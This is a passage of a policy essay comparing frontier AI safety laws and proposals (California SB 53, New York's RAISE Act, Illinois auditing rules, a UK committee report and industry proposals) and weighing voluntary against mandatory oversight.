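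SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule will be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. A court would have to decide whether omitting that estimate was misleading and, if so, whether it was reasonable. Companies might respond by explaining their uncertainty more fully or by saying less.

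### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 draws its reasoning from the Joint California Policy Working Group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Its principle was "trust but verify". Companies know most about their models, so they design the tests and safeguards and disclose their evidence, and government bodies then check the claims.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends requiring companies to disclose evidence. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure requirements respond to this dilemma by giving lawmakers a better basis for the next law.

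Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how much detail frameworks should include, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

The first decision is difficult because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 calculations by using better methods or by copying a stronger model's answers. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York gave a new state office the power to write further rules. New York may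 therefore be able to adapt faster.

Officials can check more when frameworks are detailed, and even a well-staffed regulator will struggle to prove a breach of a vague one. Sorting incident reports matters because the public can submit them too, and a few important warnings could get lost among hundreds of complaints about ordinary errors.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They disclose that one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state office that receives incident reports. The law affects all three organisations, though this doesn't discredit the analysis.

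So far, California has trusted developers more than it has checked them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year largely fits that prediction, since a watchdog group noticed the missing tiers. The attorney general can subpoena documents, but SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model.

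The whistleblower rules protect staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They don't mention outside evaluators, so an employee in the position of the three dismissed OpenAI researchers couldn't rely on the rules when talking to METR. New York's act contains no whistleblower protections.

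Illinois goes further on verification, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required such audits.

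An auditor could easily check whether a developer had assigned the risk tiers it promised. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit every year. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

### What should come next

In Britain, a committee of MPs concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation was no longer enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) credits voluntary cooperation with making the AI Security Institute's "invaluable work" possible, but finds that it doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to stop deployment.

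The third finding is the most important because a government institute can have excellent access to a model and still be unable to stop a company from releasing it. However, the committee can only make recommendations, and it acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's reach. A British power to block a release might only keep the model out of Britain.

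In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants legislation that would let governments escalate in stages, from demanding more information to restricting a developer's computing power. Testing would let outsiders check the model itself rather than the company's account of it. Governments would first need enough skilled testers, or every release would wait in a queue. Microsoft would carry less of the burden than its rivals if the rule covered only models more capable than its own.

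Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed still broader controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

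David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that established companies would be shaping regulation for their own benefit. The concern is legitimate, because compliance usually costs small companies proportionately more. A $5 million annual cost would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. Exempting smaller companies, as the state laws largely do, reduces this disadvantage. And the proposed waiting period would most hurt whichever company was ahead, which could well be Anthropic.

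California legislators introduced several new bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them. AB 1 would build on SB 53, while SB 27 would limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors at AI companies.

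Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared standards would be useful, since developers currently define even basic terms such as "Critical" differently. But the American chemical industry's experience suggests that members may not comply with a voluntary code that carries no sanctions. The body could also gain legal influence, because SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The companies could then write both their own policies and the standards that judges and auditors use to interpret them.

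### The case for staying voluntary

Companies can change a voluntary policy in weeks. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and by July 2026 its definition of an incident had proved too narrow.

Voluntary rules also let developers replace tests that have stopped working. If California had written a particular hacking puzzle into its law, developers might now be legally required to run a test that every leading model passes. SB 53 avoids this by letting companies choose their methods, but this also lets them make vague promises.

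The strongest argument for the voluntary system is that it lets companies be candid about their failures. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had missed a testing deadline and left out some basic elicitation techniques. Today, a large developer that made the same admission could give the attorney general evidence for a fine, because SB 53 penalises companies that don't follow their own frameworks. The law's good-faith exception applies to a company's statements but doesn't cover its failures to act. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against publishing such an admission, and outsiders would learn less.

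But voluntary disclosure has been uneven. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in within days of the victim's announcement. Google confirmed its models' break-ins about four months after they happened, and only once a newspaper had reported them.

Governments could preserve some candour by treating minor failures differently from serious ones. Microsoft proposes mandatory reports for defined critical incidents and a separate, protected channel for near misses and warning signs. A developer that found a botched test and reran it could then report the mistake without risking a fine. The protection would need clear limits, or companies would have an incentive to describe serious failures as near misses.
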